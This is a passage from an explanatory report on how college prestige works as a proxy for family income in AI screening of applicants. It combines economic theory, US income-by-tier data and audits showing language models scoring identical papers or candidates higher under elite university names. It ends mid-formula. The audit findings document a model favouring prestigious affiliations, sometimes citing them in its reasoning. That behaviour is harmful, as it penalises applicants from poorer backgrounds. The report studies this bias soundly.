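# College tier as a socioeconomic proxy in AI screening: how institutional prestige shapes model judgements of applicants

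## What a college name tells a screener about background and ability

College tier is a college's place in a ranking by selectivity or reputation. In the United States, the ranking runs from the Ivy League and a few comparable private universities, through the flagship state campuses and the regional public universities, to community colleges, which offer two-year degrees and turn few applicants away. Employers have long sorted applicants partly by the college on their résumé. Many now use language models for some of this sorting. These are AI systems, trained on large amounts of text, that can read an application and return a score, a choice or a written judgement. A college name is evidence of ability because selective colleges choose students largely on their academic record. It is also evidence of family background, since children of rich parents attend those colleges far more often than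 children of poor parents. Economists have studied both links for about fifty years, mostly focusing on human employers.

An application for a junior analyst job might list a bachelor's degree in economics from Stony Brook University, a campus of the State University of New York, along with two summer jobs and some software skills, but include nothing about money or parents.

Screening is the early stage of selection, when an employer or university scores, ranks or rejects applications before interviewing anyone. A language model can process a college name such as "Stony Brook" at several points during screening. First, a parser breaks the file into fields such as degree, institution, dates and skills. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes a parser that masks personal information and puts every résumé into one format before the scoring models receive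 it. Such a filter targets details like names and addresses, and leaves the college in unless its designers thought to remove it. A model may then score the application against the job description or rank it against the others. It may also write a short summary for a recruiter or another model. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) looks for bias in those summaries as well as in final outcomes, and cites work in which small disparities grow as one model's output becomes the next one's input. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that bias by educational prestige has persisted in hiring even where training had reduced demographic bias, which gives some reason to expect the college name to matter in screening.

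A proxy is a feature that carries information about another trait that the screener does not know or is not allowed to use. Here that trait is mainly socioeconomic status (SES), a person's position by family income, parents' education and occupation. A college name's credential signal is the information it carries about how well the applicant would do the job or the course. (American employment law has a similar test, called job-relatedness.) The subject is difficult mostly because the same name can carry a credential signal and be a proxy at the same time.

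### Signals and group averages

Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" (1973) gave the standard account of why employers look at degrees. In his simplest case, an employer cannot tell which applicants would produce 2 units of value and which would produce 1. Schooling adds nothing to anyone's output, but an amount y of it costs the more productive applicants y/2 and the less productive ones y. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of schooling and 1 to everyone else.

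If the employer requires schooling of y*, a less productive applicant who gets it is left with 2 − y*, which is worse than the 1 they would have without it whenever y* is above 1. A more productive applicant is left with 2 − y*/2, which is better than 1 whenever y* is below 2. So if the employer sets y* between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants get the schooling. The employer's belief is then correct, and the degree indicates productivity even though it taught nobody anything.

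The result depends on the cost of a degree falling as ability rises. Suppose that family money also lowers the cost, through tutoring, fees or connections, so that a less productive applicant from a rich family also faces a cost of only y/2 and gets the degree. A productive applicant from a poor family goes without it, because lack of money raises the cost back to y. Degree holders then include both productive applicants and less productive ones from rich families, and the employer cannot tell them apart.

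Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973), writing mainly about race, started from the employer's side. In Phelps's version the employer has an imperfect individual measure, such as a test score, and also knows the average ability of the applicant's group. The best forecast mixes them:

expected ability = r × individual score + (1 − r) × group average

Here r is the reliability of the score, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (exact). Suppose two applicants both score 70, but graduates of the first applicant's college average 60 and graduates of the second's average 50. If r is 0.5, the forecasts are 65 and 60, a five-point gap that comes entirely from where the applicants studied. If r is 0.9, the forecasts are 69 and 68, and the gap shrinks to one point. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means judging an individual by the average of a group because individual information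 is missing or hard to get. The formula implies that a careful screener should rely on the college when the rest of the file offers little evidence, and mostly ignore it when the file contains good direct evidence, such as a work sample.

Arrow added that the averages may themselves result from what employers believe. If employers expect little of a group and offer its members worse jobs, the members gain less from learning skills that employers cannot easily see, so fewer of them learn those skills and the low expectation comes true. Something similar could happen with colleges. Ambitious students who know which campuses recruiters visit will go to those campuses, and the averages there will rise even if the teaching is no better.

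### Family income by tier in the United States

The most detailed American figures come from *Income Segregation and Intergenerational Mobility Across Colleges in the United States* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2020), which linked federal tax data to college attendance for about 10.8 million people born between 1980 and 1982. It assigned each student to the college they attended for the most years between the ages of 19 and 22, and ranked parents by household income when the child was 15 to 19. Families in the bottom fifth had incomes below about $25,000 a year in 2015 dollars, and those in the top fifth had incomes above about $111,000. The paper uses "Ivy-Plus" for the eight Ivy League colleges plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford. The table gives the percentage of students from each income group.

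| Tier | Bottom fifth | Middle three fifths | Top fifth | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy-Plus | 3.8 | 27.8 | 68.4 | 14.5 |
| Highly selective public | 5.5 | 46.9 | 47.6 | 2.5 |
| Selective public | 8.4 | 57.6 | 34.1 | 1.3 |
| Non-selective four-year public | 17.0 | 65.2 | 17.7 | 0.6 |
| Two-year public and non-profit (mostly community colleges) | 14.6 | 65.5 | 19.9 | 0.5 |
| All colleges | 10.7 | 58.5 | 30.8 | 1.7 |

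Ivy-Plus colleges had more students from the top 1% of families by income than from the bottom half, which supplied 13.5% of their students. A child from the top 1% was 77 times as likely to attend one as a child from the bottom fifth. The pattern is less consistent in the lower tiers, where community colleges had a somewhat smaller share of students from the poorest families than non-selective four-year public colleges.

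Historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs) enroll a much larger share of students from the bottom fifth than Ivy-Plus colleges do. According to a White House issue brief (2024), about 24% of students at the average four-year HBCU come from the bottom fifth, more than twice the rate at the average four-year college. The HBCU figure is based on the same research project's data, which cover roughly half of four-year HBCUs.

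Tier is a coarse summary, though. Chetty and colleagues found that two-thirds of the variation in bottom-fifth shares lay within tiers rather than between them. Among selective public colleges, the share ran from 3.7% at the 10th percentile of colleges to 15.3% at the 90th. Stony Brook belongs to the highly selective public tier, where 5.5% of students came from the bottom fifth, but its own figure was 16.4%. Its top-fifth share was 30.1%, against 47.6% for the tier. A screener who knew only the tier would therefore think the analyst applicant unusually unlikely to come from a poor family, when the college's own figures suggest the reverse. A language model gets the college's name, so in principle it could draw on either level of detail.

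These students are now in their forties, more than twenty years older than someone applying for a first job today. Newer evidence suggests that the income mix at the most selective colleges has changed little. *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023) studied people due to finish high school in 2011, 2013 and 2015, and found that 15.8% of Ivy-Plus students came from families in the top 1% by income. *Despite recent efforts to make change* (Matt Barnum, Chalkbeat, 2026) covers later years, using enrolment data sorted by the income of students' neighbourhoods. At nearly 200 highly selective colleges, the share of students from lower-income neighbourhoods went from 13.2% in 2019 to 13.4% in 2025. About three-quarters of students came from affluent neighbourhoods.

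Colleges' own announcements give a rosier impression. They usually count students who qualify for Pell Grants, the federal grants for students from low- and middle-income families. About 25% of Princeton's entrants this year qualify, according to the university's *Princeton welcomes Class of 2030 that reflects continuing commitment to socio-economic diversity* (2026). An Associated Press analysis carried by Fortune (2025) found increases since 2023 at almost all of 17 highly selective colleges with new data. But the government widened Pell eligibility in 2024, so some of the increase reflects the new rules. From 2013 to 2023, when the definition was broadly stable, Chalkbeat reports that the share rose from 16% to 18% at highly selective private colleges and fell by two points at selective public ones. Some campuses have probably made real gains, but the change across the tier has been small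 so far.

### How far the name moves the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a screener should revise a guess about an applicant's family on learning the college tier:

P = P(tier | background) × P ÷ P(tier)

Start with someone who went to college, with nothing else known. From the bottom row of the table, the chance of a bottom-fifth family is 10.7% and the chance of a top-fifth family is 30.8%. Ivy-Plus colleges enrolled 0.9% of all college-goers. Working back from the published shares, they enrolled about 0.32% of college-goers from the bottom fifth and about 2.0% of those from the top fifth. The rule then gives:

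- bottom fifth, given Ivy-Plus: 0.32% × 10.7% ÷ 0.9% = 3.8%
- top fifth, given Ivy-Plus: 2.0% × 30.8% ÷ 0.9% = 68.4%

Two-year public and non-profit colleges took 35.5% of all college-goers, about 48.4% of those from the bottom fifth and about 22.9% of those from the top. So:

- bottom fifth, given community college: 48.4% × 10.7% ÷ 35.5% = 14.6%
- top fifth, given community college: 22.9% × 30.8% ÷ 35.5% = 19.9%

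The label "Ivy-Plus" multiplies the odds that an applicant comes from a top-fifth family by nearly five and cuts the odds of a bottom-fifth family to a third of what they were. "Community college" is much weaker evidence. It multiplies the odds of a bottom-fifth family by 1.4 and lowers the odds of a top-fifth family to a little over half of what they were.

College tier is poor evidence of one person's circumstances. A screener who assumed that a community college student came from a family in the bottom fifth would be wrong about 85% of the time, and the student would be more likely to come from the top fifth than the bottom. Most students in every tier grew up outside the bottom fifth. Most grew up in the top fifth only at the three most selective groups of private colleges, which together enrolled under 7% of students. Learning that someone did not attend an Ivy-Plus college raises the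 chance of a bottom-fifth family only from 10.7% to 10.8%.

A college's tier is weak evidence about any one applicant's family background, but selecting on it has a large effect across a large pool. Among 1,000 college-goers picked at random, about 107 would come from bottom-fifth families, compared with about 38 among 1,000 Ivy-Plus students. A screener who filled a shortlist from the top tier would therefore cut the number of people from poor families by nearly two-thirds, even without judging any individual's family.

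What a college name suggests about an applicant's background depends on the comparison group. About 62% of this generation attended college between 19 and 22, and those who did came from richer families on average than those who did not. Among community college students, 14.6% came from the bottom fifth, compared with 20% of everyone their age. For a job open to people without degrees, "community college" is therefore mild evidence against a poor background. It is no evidence for or against a top-fifth background, since the 19.9% share is almost exactly the population rate.

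Real applicant pools also differ from the population in the tables, which count people who enrolled, including those who never finished, and leave out nearly all international students. Someone who spent two years at a community college and then earned a bachelor's degree elsewhere may appear under either college. The base rates are also American. In India, where admission quotas reserve places by caste, a college name conveys different information.

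### What tier predicts about earnings and performance

Graduates of higher-tier colleges earn more. In the 1980–82 cohorts, median earnings at ages 32 to 34 were $82,500 for Ivy-Plus students, $41,600 for students of selective public colleges and $29,800 for those of two-year colleges. Part of the gap is selection, since some students would have earned more wherever they went. Part may be value added, meaning that the college made students more productive or gave them access to opportunities. Another part may be taste, meaning that employers like the college's name and hire or pay its graduates beyond what their work justifies. Selection and value added give a screener some reason to consider the college, but taste does not, and earnings data alone cannot isolate its effect.

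In *Estimating the Return to College Selectivity over the Career* (2011), Dale and Krueger make the best-known attempt to separate the effect of attending a selective college from existing differences between students. They linked a survey of people who entered college in 1976 and 1989 to Social Security earnings records. They reasoned that where students apply reveals some of what they know about their own ability and drive that test scores don't show. So they compared students who had applied to colleges with similar average SAT scores but attended colleges of different selectivity. Attending a more selective college appeared to raise earnings before this adjustment, but afterward the estimated return was generally indistinguishable from zero. The return remained large for Black and Hispanic students and for students whose parents had less education.

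In a survey article quoted in *Hoxby vs. Dale-Krueger on the Selectivity Premium*, the economist Caroline Hoxby called the identification strategy of Dale and Krueger's earlier 2002 paper "much less credible" than its rivals. If the students who get into a more selective college but decline to pay for it are the ones who expect to do well anyway, the less selective college looks better than it is, and the method understates the return to attending the more selective one.

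Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026), in the final version of *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, used the admissions files of several Ivy-Plus colleges to get round that problem. They looked at waitlisted applicants, some of whom later got a place. If those admitted had been stronger in some way that the data missed, other Ivy-Plus colleges should have admitted them more often too, but those colleges did not. The researchers concluded that the final choice depended on chance factors, such as an orchestra needing a certain instrument, and compared the two groups' later careers. The test assumes that these colleges value broadly the same qualities that the data missed. It would fail if one college prized mathematical talent and another artistic talent, though the researchers found no sign of this in the traits they could observe.

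For a student on that margin, attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of the average flagship public college raised the chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 50%. It nearly doubled the chance of attending an elite graduate school and almost tripled the chance of working at a prestigious firm. But in the 2023 version by Chetty, Deming and Friedman, admission from the waitlist had a small and statistically insignificant effect on a student's average rank in the earnings distribution. When they applied the older method to their own data, they again found little effect on average earnings and a large one at the very top. The two sets of findings therefore agree better than their reputations suggest, because Dale and Krueger measured average earnings and the Ivy-Plus effect is at the top of the distribution. For an analyst's job, the average seems more relevant, since the employer wants solid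 work and is not choosing a future chief executive.

Colleges may still affect what their students earn. Chetty and colleagues compared students with the same test scores, race and parental income across institutions from community colleges up. They estimated that at least 80% of the earnings gaps between colleges reflect what the colleges do, though they describe a causal reading of that figure as a strong assumption. The estimate can be consistent with Dale and Krueger's work on whether *selectivity* raises earnings, because a college can raise its students' earnings without being selective. HBCUs seem to be an example. *HBCU Enrollment and Longer-Term Outcomes* (Edwards, Ortagus and colleagues, 2023) compared Black students with similar application portfolios. Those who first enrolled at an HBCU were 14.6 percentage points more likely to earn a bachelor's degree, and their household income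 around age 30 was 5% higher. Part of the explanation is that many of them would otherwise have gone to a two-year college or to none. Ranking colleges by selectivity would not capture this kind of benefit.

Colleges select on more than ability. Chetty, Deming and Friedman found that, among applicants with the same test scores, Ivy-Plus colleges were 58% more likely to admit those from the top 1% of families by income than those from the middle class (the 70th to 80th percentiles). Preference for the children of alumni accounted for 46% of that advantage, higher ratings for non-academic qualities such as extracurricular activities for 31%, and the recruitment of athletes for 24%. At the same test scores, applicants from private high schools got much better non-academic ratings than other applicants, but no better academic ones. Flagship public colleges gave rich applicants no such advantage.

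The three factors that favour rich applicants had no relation, or a negative one, to success after college, while academic credentials such as SAT scores predicted it strongly. An Ivy-Plus name therefore gives a screener some information about future performance and some that is mainly about the applicant's parents. The parents' part is substantial. In an average entering class of 1,650, the researchers counted 261 students from the top 1%. There would have been 93 if students from those families had attended at the same rate as middle-class students with equal scores.

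However, Chetty and colleagues found that children from the richest families end up 29 percentiles above children from the poorest in the national earnings distribution, but only 11 percentiles above them among people who attended the same college. An employer who uses college to predict earnings is therefore doing more than inferring parental income, since most of the prediction holds for students of any background. But the colleges whose graduates earn the most are mostly those whose students have high-earning parents. Across colleges, the correlation between parents' average income rank and students' average earnings rank was 0.78. A screener who favours colleges with high-earning graduates will therefore also tend to favour colleges with richer students, whatever the motive.

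These findings concern earnings, which are a doubtful measure of how well people work, and there is much less direct evidence on performance. The largest study found for this report is by Vas Taras and colleagues, who described it in the NZ Herald. They tracked 28,339 students from 294 universities in 79 countries, ranked from the world's top 10 down to about 20,000th. University rank predicted performance, they wrote, "but only to a degree". They measured people who were still students, so applying the result to job performance is an assumption, though not a far-fetched one. Because the universities varied so widely in rank, a modest relationship also suggests that the difference between, say, a flagship and a good regional university would be slight. A summary by NYSSCPA (2020), the New York State accountants' society, adds that graduates of lower-ranked universities showed equal motivation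 and work ethic.

The gap in pay is much wider. The same summary reports average early-career salaries of $72,160 for graduates of ten top American colleges and $48,960 for graduates of ten City University of New York colleges, a difference of 47%. It presents this as a premium for a slight gain in effectiveness. That interpretation is probably premature, because the comparison doesn't account for subject, city or the kind of job people wanted. It also compares rich student bodies with poor ones. In the tax data, 28.7% of City University students came from the bottom fifth.

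Better evidence of taste comes from comparing applicants of more similar quality. Don Campbell reported for the University of Toronto that employers in Canada responded at different rates to virtually identical fictitious résumés that named different universities. *It takes more than merit* (2015) describes research on American academic hiring, led by the University of Colorado Boulder, in which small differences in the prestige of a doctoral university had an enormous effect on the chance of getting a faculty post. The researchers judged the advantage too great for differences in educational quality alone to explain.

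Employers' taste for certain colleges may also explain some of the Ivy-Plus effect. Chetty, Deming and Friedman define prestigious firms as those that employ a large share of Ivy-Plus graduates relative to what they pay. They exclude each student's own college from the count, and their list overlaps well with outside rankings. Still, a firm that recruits at the twelve Ivy-Plus campuses out of habit would count as prestigious, and a student hired because of that habit would be counted as the college's success. Any system that learns from past salaries or hiring decisions faces the same ambiguity, because those records mix what graduates can do with what employers have liked to see on a résumé.

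## What language models assume about people from a given college

### How training text ties a name to success

A language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous collection of text. A company biography that mentions Stanford is more likely than most to go on to mention a start-up or a senior post, so a model predicts such text better if it links the name with them. This association can form because the words often appear together, even if no writer claims that Stanford graduates are more able.

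*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measured this process for simpler facts, such as which person runs which company. It used the OLMo models, whose training text is public. The more often two things appeared together in that text, the more cleanly a model tended to represent the link between them (a correlation of 0.82). The correlations with how often each thing appeared overall were weaker (0.66 and 0.59).

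In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two American universities was wealthier, newer or larger, along with similar questions about countries, states, films and people. Early in its training, the largest model they studied, OLMo-2 32B, mostly picked whichever name had appeared more often in its training text. Name frequency best explained its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the questions, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller or older item, where the more common name is usually wrong.

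To check that the training text was the cause, the researchers trained small models on text altered to mention every country about equally often. The preference for common names became much weaker. In small models trained on ordinary text, the preference faded but never disappeared, and accuracy stayed higher when the right answer was the more familiar name. These questions have right answers that a model can learn from. The training text mostly has no right answer to "How promising is this applicant?", so training may correct a preference for familiar names less in that case. This last point is an inference, since the study did not ask the models to judge people.

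A complete application doesn't remove the association. When a model scores a file, it computes a probability for each possible score, and any word in the file, including the college name, can shift those probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance to a score of 7 and 40% to an 8, for an expected score of 7.4. A famous college might change the chances to 55% and 45%, raising the expected score to 7.45. A system that prints only the most likely score would show a 7 both times.

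In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, changing one detail about the author at a time. They compared eight highly ranked universities with eight low-ranked ones, using both printed and expected ratings. For papers the conference had accepted, one small model, Ministral 8B, printed the same rating in 94.2% of comparisons, a higher rating for the highly ranked university in 4.3%, and a higher rating for the low-ranked one in 1.5%. Its expected ratings favoured the highly ranked university in 68.6% of comparisons and the low-ranked one in 26.6%. All nine models favoured the highly ranked universities more often in their printed ratings, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had the largest gap, at about 26% against 7.5%.

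The researchers suggest that training models to behave fairly may mask a preference without removing it. Rounding probably explains part of the pattern, since a whole-number rating hides any small shift. The win rates are also a poor measure of the preference's size, because a difference of a hundredth of a point counts as a win. But some models mentioned the university when explaining their ratings. One review read, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." Another listed an affiliation with the University of Lagos as a minor concern because the author might lack resources.

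### Invented employees

In an early test for these associations, *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities*, Ranjan and Gupta (2024) asked GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude 3 Sonnet to invent short profiles of people working at Google, Meta and Microsoft. The jobs were in engineering and product management, from entry level to vice-president, and the prompts asked for a university and a gender. They collected 144 profiles from each model and counted mentions of Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Harvard. The rate was 72.45% across the three models, compared with 8.56% on the companies' LinkedIn pages.

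The 72% is the number of elite degrees mentioned per profile, not the share of profiles with one, so an invented engineer with two elite degrees counts twice. The figure was 116.67% for GPT-3.5, 72.92% for Claude and 27.78% for Gemini, so the highest was about four times the lowest.

The comparison with LinkedIn also exaggerates the gap, because the invented staff were split equally among entry-level, mid-level and senior jobs, while most of the real staff were evidently entry-level. The LinkedIn rates were about 7% for entry-level jobs, 17% for mid-level jobs and 23% for senior jobs. Weighting the three levels equally gives a benchmark of about 15.5%, and the models' rate was nearly five times that, rather than more than eight times the LinkedIn figure. For senior staff, Gemini's rate was fairly close to LinkedIn's, at 31% against 23%.

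Asking for one example at a time may also have inflated the figures, because a model that had learned the true distribution perfectly would still produce a very unrepresentative workforce if it always gave the most common university. Most of the profiles came from prompts for five people per job, which should have reduced this problem but not removed it.

All three models are now long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) suggests that the problem extends well beyond colleges. It found that simulated opinions became more skewed as models wrote more of each invented person's details. One set of invented voters gave the Democrats every state in a simulated 2024 presidential election.

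Inventing people is also a different task from judging them. A model could invent Google employees who mostly went to Stanford and still score a real applicant from Stony Brook fairly. Testing whether it does requires giving it the same work under different college names.

### Identical papers from different universities

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, ran the most detailed test of this kind. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini assess ten recent papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, a leading general science journal, under invented authors. Each paper appeared under 40 names and four universities. Harvard was paired with Bridgewater State University, about 30 miles away in Massachusetts, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus, about 90 miles away. The universities in each pair are in roughly the same region, so the main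 difference between them is prestige. GPT-4o-mini could at first identify who had really written six of the ten papers, so the researchers altered titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

The researchers ran every combination of paper, name and university 50 times for each of five prompts. They also ran each prompt 500 times with no author shown, for a total of 402,500 responses. As journal editor, the model scored the paper's quality from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it without review. As specialist reviewer, it received abstracts of recent papers in the field for comparison, then gave a second score, wrote comments and recommended for or against rejection.

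The editor's average score was 82.5 for papers from Harvard and Stanford and 81.7 for the same papers from the other two universities. The reviewer's averages were 72.4 and 72.0. The gap in the editor's scores is about 0.08 standard deviations, well under the 0.2 that researchers usually call small. The table shows the effect of the less prestigious affiliation in each field.

| Field | Editor's score | Reviewer's score | Reviewer recommends rejection |
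|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | −0.5%* | −0.5%* | 0.0 points |
| Biological sciences | −1.1%* | −1.1% | +1.6 points |
| Social sciences | −1.7%* | −0.1% | 0.0 points |

An asterisk marks an estimate that stayed significant after correction for the number of tests. Howell and colleagues ran 65 tests by field, so some false positives would be almost certain without the correction.

The evidence on rejection is much weaker. Across all fields, the less prestigious affiliation raised the reviewer's rejection rate by half a percentage point, from a base of 6.7%, which was only just significant (p = 0.045). The editor's decisions to reject barely changed.

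The choice of papers limited how large an effect could appear, since all ten had already passed review at a top journal. The editor never rejected a paper in the physical or social sciences, and its overall rejection rate was 10%, which suggests that one of the three biology papers was rejected nearly every time, whoever the author was. Howell and colleagues expect a larger effect on weaker papers, which is plausible, but they did not test any.

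Gender had little effect on average, but its effect depended on the university. At the two less prestigious universities, the reviewer recommended rejection 0.6 percentage points more often for women than for men. At Harvard and Stanford, it recommended rejection 1.0 point less often for women. Neither gap is reliable alone, but the 1.6-point difference between them remained significant after correction, as did a matching 0.6% difference in the reviewer's scores.

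The paper gives more prominence to its finding that showing any author's identity cut the reviewer's rejections by about a quarter. That finding deserves less weight, because only 500 runs of that prompt hid the author and the simple comparison (8.2% rejected with the author hidden, 6.7% with the author shown) is not significant (p = 0.22). The same small sample makes it hard to say whether the prestige gap is a penalty for some colleges or a bonus for others. The editor gave papers with no author an average of 81.4, slightly below the average for Bridgewater State and Stanislaus, so it may have been marking Harvard and Stanford up more than it was marking the others down.

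To find out why the scores differed, the researchers asked a model to invent 8,000 academic CVs for the same names, fields and universities. The invented scholars at Harvard and Stanford averaged 39 publications, compared with 15 for those at the other two universities. The Harvard and Stanford group also had about 26 times the odds of tenure, a permanent post, after adjustment for gender, race and field.

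The difference in publications is at least in the right direction, because universities like Harvard hire people mainly for research. The difference in tenure is backwards, since national figures cited in the paper show that tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. The CVs also exaggerated a real gender gap. In them, 31% of women and 55% of men had tenure, compared with 41% and 54% nationally.

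These CVs are limited evidence about the reviews. A different model, GPT-4.1-nano, wrote them, and its prompts included each university's level of prestige and an instruction to take it into account. The CVs therefore show what GPT-4.1-nano associates with prestige when a prompt highlights it. The reversed tenure pattern is still informative because the instructions also called for realistic careers, but it can't establish that GPT-4o-mini made the same assumption while reading papers.

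The audit is convincing on a narrow question. It covers one model, GPT-4o-mini, released in July 2024, and four universities from opposite ends of the prestige range. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in nine models, so GPT-4o-mini is probably not unusual, but those models also date from 2024 or early 2025. Neither result is strong evidence about the systems employers can buy today.

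### Prestige, country and need

Outside the United States, a university's name often indicates its country as well as its rank. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* tried to separate the two. Four models scored candidates from 0 to 10 in 30 scenarios covering graduate scholarships, research jobs, business loans, health research grants and development proposals. The candidates' credentials stayed the same while their names and universities changed. The table gives average scores across the four models.

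| | United States | Latin America |
|---|---|---|
| More prestigious | MIT: 7.76 | National Autonomous University of Mexico: 7.53 |
| Less prestigious | Framingham State: 7.47 | University of Guayaquil, Ecuador: 7.45 |

The more prestigious universities scored 0.19 points higher when averaged over countries (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.28). American universities scored 0.13 points higher when averaged over prestige (0.04 to 0.22). The paper concludes that prestige matters one and a half times as much as country, but the two intervals overlap too much to be confident that prestige matters more, and the country effect was slightly larger in the hiring scenarios.

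A simpler interpretation of the four averages is that these models may favor a very famous name and distinguish little among the rest. MIT scored 0.23 points above the Mexican university, and the other three were within 0.08 points of one another. In another experiment in the same paper, MIT scored 0.19 points above the University of Chile, which scored about the same as the lower-ranked National University of Colombia. This pattern would fit with training text in which a few names are very common and most are rare. But the table has only one university in each cell, so the result could also be specific to MIT.

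If that interpretation is right, a candidate from Stony Brook would have a slight disadvantage against one from MIT and little or no advantage over one from Framingham State. This is a guess, because the experiments did not include a middle-ranking American university.

A further experiment changed where the candidate had published. Replacing an obscure journal (one that the paper's first author edits) with *Nature* raised scores by 1.94 points, while replacing Guayaquil with MIT raised them by 0.34. MIT candidates led by 0.53 points when both candidates had published in the obscure journal, but by only 0.15 when both had published in *Nature*.

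Phelps's formula for statistical discrimination predicts this narrowing, because a *Nature* article is stronger evidence about the individual. The paper points out that the gap may also have narrowed because MIT candidates with a *Nature* article were already near the top of the range the models used. A famous journal is also a mark of prestige, so the experiment doesn't show that the models were responding to the research.

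Low status can also work in a person's favour. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who could share a paywalled article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. The two had the same academic rank and differed only in country, with one from a list of 32 Global North countries and the other from a list of 80 Global South countries. Averaged over both orders of presentation, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the person from the Global South 87% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 81% and GPT-4o 75%. Two small models usually chose the person from the Global North, with Llama 3.1 8B choosing the person from the Global South 30% of the time and Gemma 3n 15%.

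For the three large models, the preference mostly followed national income. If the Global South country was ten times richer, its odds of selection were about a tenth as high. When both countries had the same income, the estimated chance of choosing the Global South was 48% for Claude, 60% for Gemini and 35% for GPT-4o. The models' explanations often mentioned limited resources and fair access to knowledge. The small models hardly responded to income and were more sensitive to which person the prompt listed first.

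In separate tests with four people of different academic rank, GPT-4o and Gemini nearly always chose the PhD candidate over the undergraduate, the postdoctoral researcher and the tenured professor. Claude usually did too, but when the request was for the professor's own CV, it chose the tenured professor 73% of the time. The models may have favoured the PhD candidate partly because that description mentioned a dissertation, while the descriptions of the two more senior people gave no purpose.

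None of these tests varied the requester's college. The paper compares its results with an email experiment on human researchers by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which a fictional Pakistani doctoral student asking for datasets got more replies as a student at New York University than as one at a lower-ranked university in Lahore. AlDahoul and colleagues treat the contrast with their large models as only suggestive, because the humans were answering real emails and the models had to make a choice. In a pilot that showed each model one request at a time, the models approved every request.

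The two 2026 papers seem to disagree about country, since one found a small advantage for American universities and the other a large preference for people from poor countries. The difference in tasks probably accounts for much of this. Scoring a candidate from 0 to 10 means judging how good they are, while choosing between two otherwise identical people calls for a tie-breaker, and financial need is an obvious one. A less prestigious college might therefore lower an applicant's score for a job but help them get a hardship grant. The scholarship scenarios don't settle this, because they were about graduate admission. The more prestigious universities scored 0.16 points higher in those scenarios, with an interval that included zero.

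### Whether prestige is a reasonable shortcut

One objection is that prestige is informative, so it is sensible for a model to use it. This has been hard to rule out in studies of human reviewers. *Personal attributes of authors and reviewers, social bias*, an analysis of one publisher and two sets of computer science conferences, found that the characteristics of authors' institutions had moderate to large effects on review outcomes, but its method could not determine whether those institutions had submitted better papers. An audit with identical papers removes that doubt, because only the institution's name can have caused the difference.

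Howell and colleagues go further and argue that the name carried no information about papers with identical content, so any effect it had was bias. This conclusion is too strong, because the model saw each paper alone and couldn't know that the researchers had also submitted it under other names. A careful reader who can't judge a paper perfectly might give the affiliation a little weight, and would then also give identical papers different scores.

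Phelps's formula shows how much leaning would be reasonable. With r as the reliability of the model's reading, the justified gap between two identical papers is:

gap = (1 − r) × difference between the group averages

The editor's gap was 0.83 points. If reading a paper gives a reliability of 0.9, papers from Harvard and Stanford would have to be 8.3 points better on average to justify that gap, and a difference of that size is not absurd. If the reliability is 0.98, they would have to be about 42 points better, which is hard to believe because the editor's scores only ranged from 50 to 100.

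The reply therefore gets weaker as the work itself gives a model more information. With a full paper to read, most of what Harvard contributed, such as good laboratories and expert colleagues, should already be visible in the methods and results. Adding points for the name counts those advantages twice. The task in the prompts was also to judge the quality of the manuscript, not how well its author is likely to do next.

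The pattern across fields only partly supports the reply. Howell and colleagues suggest that affiliation is a better guide in biology, where results depend on laboratory resources, than in social science, where readers can more often check the argument or data. Yet the editor's largest penalty was in social science. The reviewer's largest estimate was in biology, as they would predict, but it narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

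Models may also be unreliable judges of work. In *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, three newer models (ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) scored research abstracts. Their scores agreed moderately with those of human experts on overall quality but were much less reliable on subjective criteria. If a college name influences a model's judgements, it seems likely to do so on subjective criteria such as "potential".

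Prestige is more useful for judging job and college applications than for judging papers, and more likely to affect the score. An editor can read the paper itself, but a résumé mostly describes work that the screener can't see. The analyst applicant from Stony Brook offers two summer jobs and a list of software skills, so r is lower and the formula gives the college more weight. An employer also has to make a forecast and fill a limited number of places, unlike an editor judging one paper at a time. Howell and colleagues varied where an author worked, whereas an applicant's college is where they earned a degree. The requester study is even less comparable because it varied only country and rank. Experiments that change the college on a job application are better evidence for hiring than these studies.

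A gap as small as the editor's could still matter in a selective process. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and an employer interviews the top 10% of applicants. If a college name lowered the scores of a group that would otherwise pass at that rate by 0.08 standard deviations, the group's pass rate would fall to about 8.7%. Roughly one in eight of those who would otherwise have been interviewed would be rejected.

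## Job applications that differ only in the college named

### How a substitution audit works

A substitution audit submits the same application many times and changes only one cue. To test how the college affects a model's judgement of the analyst applicant from Stony Brook, a researcher would replace Stony Brook with another college on the résumé and change any details that give the college away, such as a university email address. The degree, dates, summer jobs, skills and job advertisement would stay the same. The model then reads each version in a fresh session with the same prompt, so any consistent difference in its answers comes from the college's name.

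Replacing Harvard with Stony Brook changes the college's region and private status as well as its tier, so a gap between the two applications would mix the effects of all three. Howell and colleagues paired universities from the same region for this reason. Community colleges are harder to test because swapping in a two-year college would change the qualification as well as the name.

Two figures usually summarise the results:

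average gap = sum of (score with college A − score with college B) ÷ number of pairs

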